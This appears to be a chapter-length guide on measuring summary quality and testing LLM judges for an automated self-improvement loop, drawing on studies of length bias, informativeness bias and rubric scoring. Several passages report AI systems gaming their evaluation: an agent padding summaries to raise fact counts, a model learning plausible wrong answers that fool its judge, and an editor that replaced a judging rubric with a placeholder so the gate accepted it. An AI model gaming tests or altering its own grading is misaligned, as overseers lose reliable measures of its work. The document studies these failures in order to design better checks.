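ROUGE compares wording, so a summary can lose points when it expresses a correct point in different words. Counting facts avoids this. Let F be the number of separate facts from the source that the summary states correctly. The easiest way to raise F is to add another true sentence about anything in the source, which is what the agent did in the overnight loop. For the auditor who will never see the report, F is close to the right measure, and C is the best of the four summaries. F is wrong for the manager because it counts the budget overrun and the name of the consultancy equally.

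Facts per word, F / L, falls when the agent pads. But it still doesn't distinguish needed facts from others, and it rewards facts that take few words to state, such as names, dates and sums of money. "Costs rose 4%" states one fact in three words, so its density is 0.33, higher than that of any of the four summaries in the table. The agent can also raise the density by cutting the words that connect one fact to the next, which often explain why a fact matters.

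Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested how dense readers like a summary to be, measuring density as entities (people, places, organisations and other specific details) per token. They had GPT-4 write a deliberately vague summary of a news article and then rewrite it four times at about the same length, adding one to three entities each time. For each of 100 articles, four of the researchers read the five versions in random order and picked a favourite.

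| Version | Entities per token | Share of first-place votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 15.5% |

Adams and colleagues put the preferred density at about 0.15 entities per token, or one entity every seven tokens, because the median vote went to the third version. The human-written summaries had about the same density (0.151). However, the second version received the most votes, and the four readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.112, where 1 is full agreement). The exact optimum is therefore uncertain, but it more clearly lies somewhere in the middle, since the densest version received half as many votes as the second. A loop that maximised entities per token would have made the summaries denser than readers preferred.

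The densest summaries were also harder to read. When GPT-4 rated the summaries for coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, the average fell at every step, from 4.96 to 4.61. In one example, a rewrite added the size of a television network's audience. To make room, it squeezed the cyberattack on the network and the director who confirmed it into one awkward phrase, and readers preferred the earlier version. These results come from news articles and readers with no particular decision to make, so the figure of 0.15 shouldn't be applied to the managers' briefings.

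### Why information is not usefulness

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the amount of information in a message depends on how surprising the message is. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. The average over all possible messages is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that a project is over budget. By Shannon's measure, learning that it is over budget carries 3 bits of information. The project's six-digit contract number carries about 20 bits if every number is equally likely. The manager's decision to read the report, pass it on or ignore it carries at most 1.6 bits. The contract number therefore carries more than six times as much information as the overrun, and more than twelve times as much as the decision the summary is meant to support.

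Information theory deals with how many bits it takes to transmit a message and deliberately leaves out what the message means, so bits are a poor score for a summary. The easiest way to raise the score is to include serial numbers, exact times and unusual wording, and a string of random letters would score even higher.

Peyrard (2018) tried to build a better measure from the same mathematics in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*. The theory treats a text as a collection of units of meaning. For each unit, let s be its share of the summary, t its share of the source text and k its share of what the reader already knows or expects. Peyrard defines three quantities, leaving out a constant in the first.

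| Quantity | Formula | How to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Σ s log s | Keep repeating the same few units |
| Relevance | Σ s log t | Favour units that are common in the source |
| Informativeness | −Σ s log k | Favour units the reader does not expect |

A good summary has low redundancy and high values of the other two, but an agent could exploit any of them alone. To maximise relevance, it would repeat the source's most frequent point over and over. To maximise informativeness, it would write about nothing but the least expected detail. Peyrard therefore combines them into one score for importance:

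importance = −redundancy + α × relevance + β × informativeness

The designer chooses the weights α and β. The score is highest when each unit's share of the summary is proportional to t^α / k^β, so the ideal summary concentrates on what is common in the source but new to the reader. Unlike ROUGE and fact counts, this score accounts for what the managers already know. Background that every manager knows has a high k, so it gets little space.

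Even so, surprising detail can take up most of the summary. Suppose 60% of a report is background, 30% is about the budget overrun and 10% is contract numbers. The corresponding shares of the manager's knowledge are 90%, 9% and 1%. With both weights set to 1, the ratios t / k are 0.67, 3.3 and 10, and the ideal summary would be 5% background, 24% overrun and 71% contract numbers, which the manager doesn't know but has no use for either.

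Peyrard's framework can address this if the designer lets k represent the reader's interests as well as knowledge, with a low k for whatever the reader wants to hear about. If the overrun gets a very low k and the contract numbers a high one, the ideal summary is almost entirely about the overrun. But the designer still has to decide what the manager needs, because the formula only uses that judgement as an input.

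Peyrard also compared the scores with human ratings of content, using summaries from 112 systems entered in two public evaluations in 2008 and 2009. The units were words, which Peyrard acknowledges are a crude stand-in for units of meaning. The more telling task was to summarise new documents for a reader who had already seen ten earlier ones, because the earlier documents gave k a realistic value. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement with the human ratings was only 0.086 for informativeness alone, 0.192 for relevance and 0.211 for the combined score, barely above the 0.205 of a method from 1969. On ordinary summaries the combined score did better, at 0.294 against 0.225 for the best older method. But in that test every word in the source had the same k, so informativeness could hardly vary and contributed little to the result. In both tests, the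 agreement is too weak to trust the score as the only target of an overnight loop.

### Asking people which summary is better

A designer could ask people to choose between summaries instead of scoring them with formulas. Two large-scale experiments at OpenAI did this, training summarisers to produce summaries that people preferred.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) hired labellers to pick the best of four summaries, about 60,000 times. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a version of GPT-2 to write summaries that the reward model would score highly. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

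The model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, choosing them in 55% and 60% of comparisons respectively. The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and a labeller in a hurry can check it quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

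Copying had the advantage of accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model's were accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The copying model would have been the right choice if the purpose had been to avoid false statements above all else, but nobody had written down whether that was the purpose.

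In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labellers more carefully and stayed in close contact with them. They also defined a good summary as one that conveyed a Reddit post faithfully, in fewer than 48 tokens, to someone who could read only the summary. Labellers preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time.

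The model had also learned to write longer summaries than people did. Controlling for length lowered its win rate by about five points, to around 65%. Length accounted for roughly a quarter of its lead over an even split, even though the task left little room for summaries to differ in length. The rest of the lead appears to be real. Preferring fuller summaries was also reasonable, because the imagined reader had no access to the post. That reader is closer to the auditor than to the manager, so a designer who used these preference data for the managers' briefings would be optimizing for the wrong purpose.

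The same experiment provides further evidence against ROUGE. On summaries from a weaker model, ROUGE scores matched the labellers' preferences about 57% of the time. On summaries from the model trained on those preferences, they matched about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A measure can thus be of some use for telling bad summaries from mediocre ones but useless for choosing between two good ones, which a loop has to do after its first few successes.

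Sun and colleagues found that the wording of the question matters too. They showed people the opening sentences of news articles, cut off at four different lengths, and asked how well each extract captured the article's key points. The average rating rose from 4.13 out of 7 for the shortest to 5.22 for the longest, as expected, since longer extracts contain more. But when they asked how efficiently each extract made its main point, the ratings showed no clear trend with length. Neither question put readers under time pressure. People who have unlimited time and have agreed to read everything don't represent a manager between meetings well, and the models that often replace them as judges have their own length bias.

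### What evaluators measure now

Recent work on summaries mostly reports several scores side by side. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) is typical. Models and people first draw up a list of the source's key facts and keep only those that everyone agrees are key. The study then computes three scores:

- completeness = key facts in the summary / all key facts
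- conciseness = summary sentences that contain a key fact / all summary sentences
- faithfulness = facts in the summary that the source supports / all facts in the summary

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses the same formulas for completeness and conciseness, and *DUALVIEW* (2026) has a language model estimate similar scores directly from the text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead uses a rubric, with a model scoring informativeness, faithfulness and conciseness separately.

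Scoring completeness and conciseness separately is clearly better for the four summaries than a single count of facts, because it shows differences that the count misses. If the key facts are the manager's five and each fact takes one sentence, B and C both have a completeness of 100%, but B's conciseness is 50% and C's is only 23%. D, which has the most facts per word, scores 40% on completeness and 25% on conciseness.

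These measures have weaknesses too. Conciseness counts sentences, not words, so an agent could join C's 22 facts into five long sentences, each with one needed fact. C would then score 100% on completeness and conciseness, and on faithfulness if its facts were right, but it would still be 300 words long.

The designer also has to combine the scores into a single decision at the gate, and the method can change the winner. If the designer uses the F1 formula, with completeness as recall and conciseness as precision, A gets 0.73 and B gets 0.67. A wins because the formula penalises B for its five unneeded facts, even though the manager has time to read them. But A leaves out a fact the manager needs, so choosing it is a serious mistake if that fact is a legal risk.

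The choice of key facts matters more than either problem. In these studies, a fact is key if annotators or a well-informed reader would consider it essential to the source. That definition suits a general reader, but a manager may already know a report's central finding, and the one sentence that should change the manager's decision may be in an appendix.

Some evaluators now give brevity priority over coverage. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) tells its model judge to weigh coverage only if a summary is concise. A summary as long as its source fails however much it covers, but a 1,200-word summary of a 3,600-word report could still pass. To prevent that, the designer would have to base the limit on the half-minute the reader has, rather than on the length of the source.

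### What the reader can answer in time

The most direct measure is to give a reader the summary for a set time, such as 30 seconds, then take it away and ask questions that matter to the reader's decision. The score is the fraction answered correctly. To avoid crediting the summary for what the reader already knew, the designer can subtract the score of a similar reader who hasn't seen it.

Testing summaries on a task is an old idea. Sun and colleagues cite a 1999 evaluation in which summaries of varying length helped people more with their tasks than those of a fixed length. They also cite a 2008 study in which the length people preferred depended on what they were looking for.

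An overnight loop needs an approximation. One option is the last column of the table, the number of needed facts in the first 120 words. Before the loop starts, someone who knows what the summaries are for marks the needed facts in each test report. A script then cuts each summary off at 120 words, and a model checks which marked facts remain. For 20 test reports with five needed facts each, a manager would have to mark 100 facts, which takes effort but only has to happen once.

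Unlike a count of facts, this score can fall when the agent adds a true sentence. A sentence added near the top moves everything below it closer to the cut-off and may push a needed fact past the cut-off. The paragraph on methods that the agent added overnight would not have raised the score and might have lowered it. The score also rewards putting the important facts first, which none of the other formulas do.

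The winner also changes with the reader, as it should. Suppose B's needed facts are evenly spread. A manager with 15 seconds would get two needed facts from B and four from A, so A would win. A manager with 75 seconds could finish C, which would then tie with B. The designer can therefore reuse the measure for another reader by changing the time and the list of needed facts.

An agent can still raise the score without helping anyone. If it can see the marked facts, it can write them into the skill, much as Codex wrote verse numbers into its program, without improving the summaries of new reports. It can also compress the first 120 words into abbreviations that are easy for a model to decode but hard for a manager. Text after the cut-off doesn't affect the score, so a 1,200-word summary that opens with the whole of B scores the same as B. The designer would therefore also need to limit total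 length.

The approximation also assumes that the manager takes in every word they read. A model that checks 120 words for five facts will find nearly all of them, but a person who reads those words once, quickly, will miss some or forget them a minute later. The count is therefore closer to the most the manager could learn than to what they will remember. To measure the difference, the designer can have a few managers read some of the same summaries under a time limit and compare their answers with the model's count.

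## Testing the model that does the judging

Language models are good at the narrow task of checking whether a marked fact appears in a summary. Many improvement loops use a model for a much broader task, judging how good a summary is or which of two is better. If the model favors long summaries, the loop will produce a skill that writes long summaries. The designer can measure this preference before the loop starts, using a few dozen summaries.

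### How length gets into a verdict

The gate only has to choose between the old skill and the new one, so comparing their summaries suits it better than scoring each one separately. However, the order of the summaries can affect the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a fairly accurate judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

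Length can sway either kind of verdict even when nobody has asked for length. Sometimes the prompt is partly why. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a common judging prompt that lists "depth, and level of detail" among the things to consider, and a 1,200-word summary has more of both than a 120-word one. Training probably contributes too, because many models learned partly from human ratings, and people who rate texts without time pressure often prefer the fuller one, as OpenAI's labellers did.

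A judge is sometimes right to prefer the longer text. It should pick a 90-word summary over a 60-word one if the extra words describe a legal risk the shorter one leaves out, but not if they only restate the report's title. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates bias from error. A judge makes an error when it misjudges quality, and it is biased when its verdict changes with something irrelevant to the task while the quality stays the same.

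To measure length bias in this sense, they took 291 pairs of answers for which people had preferred one answer. A model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, and a stronger model confirmed that the better answer was still better. After these changes, 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% for o4-mini and 66.0% for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude and o4-mini had been about equally accurate on the original pairs, at 88.7% and 89.0%, so a designer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in length bias.

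The manager's summary can be too long even if everything in it is informative. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a judge's preference into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts the finding that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass. The overnight loop increased the summaries' information mass by adding true paragraphs one at a time.

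### Adding filler and removing content

A test with only padded texts can't show whether a judge that resists padding detects it or just misses differences between texts. Soumik (2026) combined two kinds of pairs in *Judging the Judges* to distinguish these cases.

Each of the 50 expansion pairs contained a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie or slightly prefer the short answer. Each of the 25 truncation pairs contained a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, ending at a complete sentence. In these pairs, the longer answer is better.

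Soumik scored the expansion pairs as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The score runs from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer), and ties count for neither answer. Different kinds of judge should produce different combinations of results on the two tests.

| What the judge responds to | Expansion score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
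| Length only | Positive | Nearly 100% |
| Quality | Zero or negative | Nearly 100% |
| Neither | Zero | About 50% |

Soumik tested five judges with a plain prompt, then with one that required step-by-step reasoning. With a third, combined prompt, the judges also gave scores on five criteria and saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Expansion, plain | Expansion, step by step | Expansion, combined | Truncation accuracy, plain |
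|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers. GPT-4o and Claude did not, and they still recognised the complete answers. Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs in 50, so the preference for concise answers that Soumik describes could be chance.

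Tuning a judge only by its agreement with people can strengthen its preference for longer answers. On a separate set of 400 comparisons, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But it also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, including the two that had resisted padding.

The expansion pairs are flawed because in 16 of the 50, the expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever text was longer, which in these cases was the original, not the padded version. The experiments also date from April to June 2025, and all five models now have successors.

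A larger study of newer models seems to contradict these results. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on existing pairs of answers. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21. They suggest that developers no longer need to prioritize length bias when they check a judge with a standard comparison prompt.

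However, all five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for padding, had a correlation of 0.0011. This is probably because the answers came from different models and differed in many ways besides length, which could hide a preference for padding. A padded pair removes most of those other differences. Newer judges may well favor padding less, but a correlation of this kind can't establish that, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other prompts and tasks.

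### More informative but wrong

Judges can also favour an answer for containing more information, whatever its length. Zou and colleagues studied vision-language judges, which compare answers to questions about images. They call an answer informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply with explanations, facts, context or examples. One question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly replied that the image didn't show it, while the other invented a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name could not be determined.

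To measure this, they divided the test pairs according to whether the answer that people preferred was the more informative one:

informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when it is less informative

GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of the pairs where the better answer was more informative and 26.3% of the pairs where it was less informative, a bias of 59.0 points. Random guessing would have been right in about 50% of the second group. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%.

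Matching the length of the answers only reduced GPT-4o's bias to 44.6 points, so a word limit wouldn't solve this problem. In a more successful method, the judge first corrected both answers against the image, merged them into one reference, and compared each original answer with it. This raised accuracy on the difficult pairs, but only to 45.3%.

GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, which may have inflated its own figure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a bias of 40.6 points under the same labels. These answers were about images, so the exact numbers won't apply to summaries. The equivalent risk for the manager is that a judge will score an exact but invented cost figure above an accurate statement that the report gives none. The bias is also a reason to expect a judge to choose the fact-packed summary D over A, which is equally short but serves the manager better.

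### More convincing but no more correct

The texts discussed so far were fixed, and nobody had written them to score well with the judge. In an improvement loop, each new version exists because the judge scored the last one highly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains against a judge without access to the correct answer.

The model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it by rewarding the ones it accepted. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou made it answer without working through the problem. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, which suggests the judge caused it.

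The model had learned to make errors that looked plausible, not simply to exploit a length bias, since the wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before. The gap between passing the judge and being correct can also grow without training. In a programming task, Zhou had a judge choose among 16 programs for each problem. The share of chosen programs that the judge accepted exceeded the share that worked by 59 percentage points, compared with 20 for a single program. Choosing raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%.

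Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of them. The judge had been able to solve the problems, but seeing a plausible answer led it to agree.

The gap was much smaller, at 9 points, where the model was already good at the task and got 84% right after reasoning first. The remedy also needs a question with one right answer, and Zhou leaves open-ended writing to future work. For summaries, the closest equivalent would be to have the judge read the report and list what the manager needs before it sees either summary. Using facts the manager has marked would be better still.

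### Correcting for length afterwards

Researchers have tried to remove the effect of length from a judge's scores without changing the judge itself. The best-known attempt concerned AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

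They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is:

P(win) = logistic(a + c × tanh(d / s) + q)

In this formula, a stands for the quality of the model, q for the difficulty of the instruction, d for the difference in length, s for the typical size of that difference and c for how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function makes the effect level off for large differences, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won with answers of equal length. If a + q is −0.2, c is 1 and the model's answers are longer by s, it wins 64% of the time, compared with 45% when the length term is removed.

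The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's rankings come from people voting between anonymous models. But the corrected score could still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29%.

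For the summary skill, the correction measures the wrong thing. It estimates which summary would win if both were the same length, but the manager has to read the summary at its actual length. The correction would remove a 1,200-word summary's unfair advantage over a 120-word one, but it wouldn't penalize the longer summary for taking five minutes to read.

### A test with 40 pairs

The designer can adapt Soumik's method to the company's own summaries, starting with 40 reports and a good 120-word summary of each. To make the padded version, the designer adds about 120 words of true but unneeded material from the report, such as methods and background. This material goes between the existing sentences so that some of the needed facts move past the point where the manager stops reading. To make the cut version, the designer deletes one sentence that contains a needed fact. Someone who knows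 what the summaries are for should confirm that the original is the best of the three.

The formatting should stay the same, because most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, while two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A model other than the judge should write the padding, in case the judge favours its own wording. The judge should get exactly the same prompt it will get in the loop, including the statement of purpose.

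Next, the designer should show the judge each original against its padded version and against its cut version, in both orders, which makes 160 comparisons. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of judges that compare summaries, counts a win only if the judge picks the same summary both times and otherwise records a tie. This rule can turn correct verdicts into ties. On a benchmark where one answer was clearly better, that lowered the accuracy of one of Soumik's judges by 11 points. If the gate keeps the old skill after a tie, ties don't let padding through, but they may block good edits, so the designer should record them too.

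Suppose three judges give these results.

| Judge | Padded version wins | 95% interval | Cut version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14 of 40 (35%) | 22–50% | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0–13% |
| Y | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 3–20% | 2 of 40 (5%) | 1–17% |
| Z | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0–9% | 31 of 40 (78%) | 62–88% |

The intervals show how far the true rate might plausibly be from the one observed. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of pairs and z is 1.96:

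(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Judge X detects missing facts but often picks the padded summary. The cut versions show that Judge Z mostly picks the shorter summary, which is why it seems unaffected by padding. A loop that used it would trim the summaries until they were useless. Only Judge Y does reasonably well on both padding and missing facts.

The threshold depends on how much damage a wrong verdict would do. A designer willing to let through one padded version in five could reject any judge whose interval extends above 20% on either test. With 40 pairs per test, a judge could then make at most three mistakes on each, since four would raise the upper end to 23%. If the limit were 10%, a judge could make no mistakes on 40 pairs, but could make four on 100.

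Before rejecting a judge, the designer should test the pairs by having a manager compare about ten originals with their padded versions, at half a minute per summary. If the manager prefers four of the padded versions, the padding may contain something useful, or the written purpose may be wrong. Ten verdicts are too few to measure the manager's preference precisely. Even if the manager picks only one padded version, the confidence interval for how often they prefer padding runs from 2% to 40%.

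The manager should also compare some originals with cut versions, because on the padded pairs alone, Judge Z would agree with the manager nine times out of ten just by choosing the shorter text. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. On one of their benchmarks, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48.

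Repeating the test on the same 40 pairs doesn't make the sample larger. One judge in the same study, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly identical verdicts every time but strongly favoured one of the two positions. The intervals also don't account for kinds of padding that the editor might find but nobody included in the test. If the designer changes the judge's prompt or model, they have to start the test again, since in Soumik's experiments a better prompt brought back the bias that the plain one had avoided.

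### Keeping the editor and the judge apart

A judge that passes its tests can still fail in the improvement loop if it also proposes the changes. In *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, Melnyk and Dai (2026) explain that Google's loop for improving agents follows the rule that whatever proposes a change never grades it. They warn that an optimizer that grades itself learns to exploit the metric instead of improving the agent.

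One common argument for this rule is that models tend to favour their own writing (self-preference), but it is unclear how strong this tendency is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model which always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary win rates. In the summary loop, the same model usually writes the summaries before and after an edit, so a judge's preference for that model's style should largely cancel out.

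The stronger argument is that an editor will probably grade its edit using the same assumption that led it to make the edit. For example, it may add a paragraph on methods because it assumes that detail helps the reader, then grade the result on the same assumption. The agent that edited a website accepted three harmful changes in a row this way.

An editor that can change the grading can break it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a loop meant to improve a judge of software quality by rewriting its instructions. The editor replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, so the scoring script filled in 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate accepted the placeholder. In the later design, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts the edit and a third grades it. None of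 them can run tests or apply changes, and a mechanical check can overrule the grader's approval. A summary loop could use such a check to reject any summary over 130 words before the judge sees it.

Separating the editor from the judge doesn't remove a bias they share. If both think that more detail is better, the editor will add detail and the judge will approve it, even if they come from different companies. Melnyk and Dai advise developers to trust the difference between two scores more than either score alone. Taking the difference cancels a bias that affects both versions equally, such as general leniency, but it doesn't cancel length bias, which adds more to the longer summary's score.

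Adding more judges may not help either. Majority voting works when each judge is right more often than wrong and the judges make different mistakes. When each judge tends to prefer padded summaries, voting can strengthen that bias. If each of three judges independently picks the padded summary 70% of the time, the majority picks it 78% of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is 90%.

In practice, judges' mistakes are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges make errors with an average correlation r, they are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The nine judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.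 If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judging model. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, a panel of three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree before an answer was accepted.

The designer can run the 40-pair test on a second judge and see whether it fails on the same pairs as the first. If it does, giving the judges different information may help more than switching to another model. The 120-word cut-off used for counting needed facts would also work here, because text past the cut-off can't affect the judge's decision.

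## Writing the metric out in full

The designer now has a written purpose, a list of the facts a manager needs from each test report, and a judge with known weaknesses. The gate still needs a rule that turns these into one decision. After Langfuse's experiment, Lotte concluded that what the loop tries to raise (the target function) matters more than how well it searches (the optimizer).

The simplest part of such a rule is a check, which is a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether a summary has at most 120 words. A rubric is a written list of criteria. A grader checks each one and combines the results into a score. A hard limit is a check that every version must pass, however well it does on everything else. The gate also needs one quantity to raise, so that it can choose between two versions that both meet the hard limits.

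### Limits and weights

Most rubrics give each criterion a weight and add up the results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical formula, in which criterion k has a weight w that is positive for something the text should do and negative for a fault. The grader sets g to 1 if the criterion describes the text and to 0 if it doesn't.

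score = (Σ w × g over the positive criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over the faults) / Σ |w| over all criteria

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a text earns points both for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding faults. Suppose a rubric for the briefing has nine content criteria and one fault, "takes more than half a minute to read", each worth one point. A 1,200-word summary that meets all nine content criteria but has the fault scores 0.9. A 120-word summary that meets seven of them and avoids the fault scores 0.8. The gate keeps the longer summary because its two extra content criteria add two points, while the fault loses it only one.

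The designer could make the fault worth five points. The short summary would then beat the long one by 0.86 to 0.64, but a 120-word summary that met only five of the nine content criteria would also beat it, with 0.71. To set the weight, the designer has to know how much content a manager would give up to save four and a half minutes.

A penalty that grows with length has the same difficulty. Suppose the gate counts the facts in a summary and subtracts λ points for every 100 words. For summaries A to D, which contain 6, 10, 22 and 8 facts in 60, 120, 300 and 60 words, the scores are:

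| Penalty per 100 words (λ) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | **22.0** | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.2 | **10.0** | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −2.0 | **3.2** |

No penalty of this form can select B, the best summary for the manager, because B scores higher than C only if λ is above 6.7 and higher than D only if λ is below 3.3. As the designer raises λ, the highest-scoring summary changes directly from C, which is far too long, to D, which is short and mostly irrelevant.

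A hard limit of 120 words rules out C regardless of its content. Among the other three, B has the most facts, but only because it is the longest. If the managers had 15 seconds and the designer lowered the limit to 60 words, only A and D would remain, and D would score higher, with eight facts to A's six, even though D has two of the facts the manager needs and A has four. The limit controls how much the manager reads but not whether it is worth reading, so the designer also has to change what is counted. Counting only needed facts selects A under the 60-word limit and B under the 120-word limit.

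Limits suit requirements for which nothing else can compensate. No number of cost figures makes up for a missing legal risk, but a manager might accept one cost figure in place of another. The half-minute requirement falls between these cases, since a manager would hardly notice if a summary ran to 125 words. A limit of 120 words would still reject a 125-word summary that included an extra needed fact, while a weighted term would not. But the limit wrongly rejects only summaries just over 120 words, whereas an agent that finds a weak penalty can keep adding words indefinitely.

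Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) object to weighted sums on similar grounds in *ExecRubrics*. A sum treats the criteria as independent, so it can't express that one matters only if another holds, or that one failure overrides everything else. Their example is a medical question that mentions a penicillin allergy. An answer that recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, without a warning could still earn points for clarity and completeness. They therefore had language models translate rubrics into short Python programs, which can contain conditions and penalties.

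The programs then had to pick the better answer in each pair. The best ones were right 91% of the time on a benchmark of arguments and 75% on one of general helpfulness, compared with 76% and 62% for an open model that applied the same rubrics in words. On medical answers, the best program was right only 53% of the time, close to guessing. Each of these figures is the best of nine variants, which makes the method look better than it is. The programs also gave every criterion equal weight and added up the results, so the experiment doesn't show how much overrides help.

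For the summary skill, a program should count the words, because it does so exactly and with very little compute. A model should decide whether a sentence conveys a particular legal risk. Someone also needs to read the program before the loop starts. One of the generated scoring functions declared a maximum of 20 points, although its parts added up to 19.

Averaging can turn a limit back into a weight. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical answer no points if it contains a listed safety error, such as altering a patient's test results, so nothing else in that answer can make up for the error. But the benchmark then adds up the points over all its questions, so a model can offset a dangerous answer with good answers elsewhere. This does little harm in a benchmark that also reports safety separately,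 as this one does.

If missing a legal risk only sets that report's score to zero, a gate could accept a version that misses more legal risks than the old one. Suppose the old skill finds four of the five needed facts in each of 20 test reports and never misses a legal risk, for a total of 80. A new version finds all five in 18 reports but misses a legal risk in the other two, which score zero. Its total is 90, so the gate accepts it. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit on missed legal risks to the version as a whole.

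### The summary metric, clause by clause

The briefing's statement of purpose can now become a metric. Suppose one of the five needed facts is a breach of data-protection law, and A and D both leave it out.

| Purpose | Metric | Role | Summaries excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager has thirty seconds | The whole summary has at most 120 words | Limit | C |
| Never omit a legal or safety risk | The summary states every marked legal or safety risk | Limit | A and D |
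| Not written down | The report supports every statement in the summary | Limit | None |
| The manager must decide what to do with the report | Number of needed facts in the summary | Quantity to raise | None, but it ranks B above A, and A above D |
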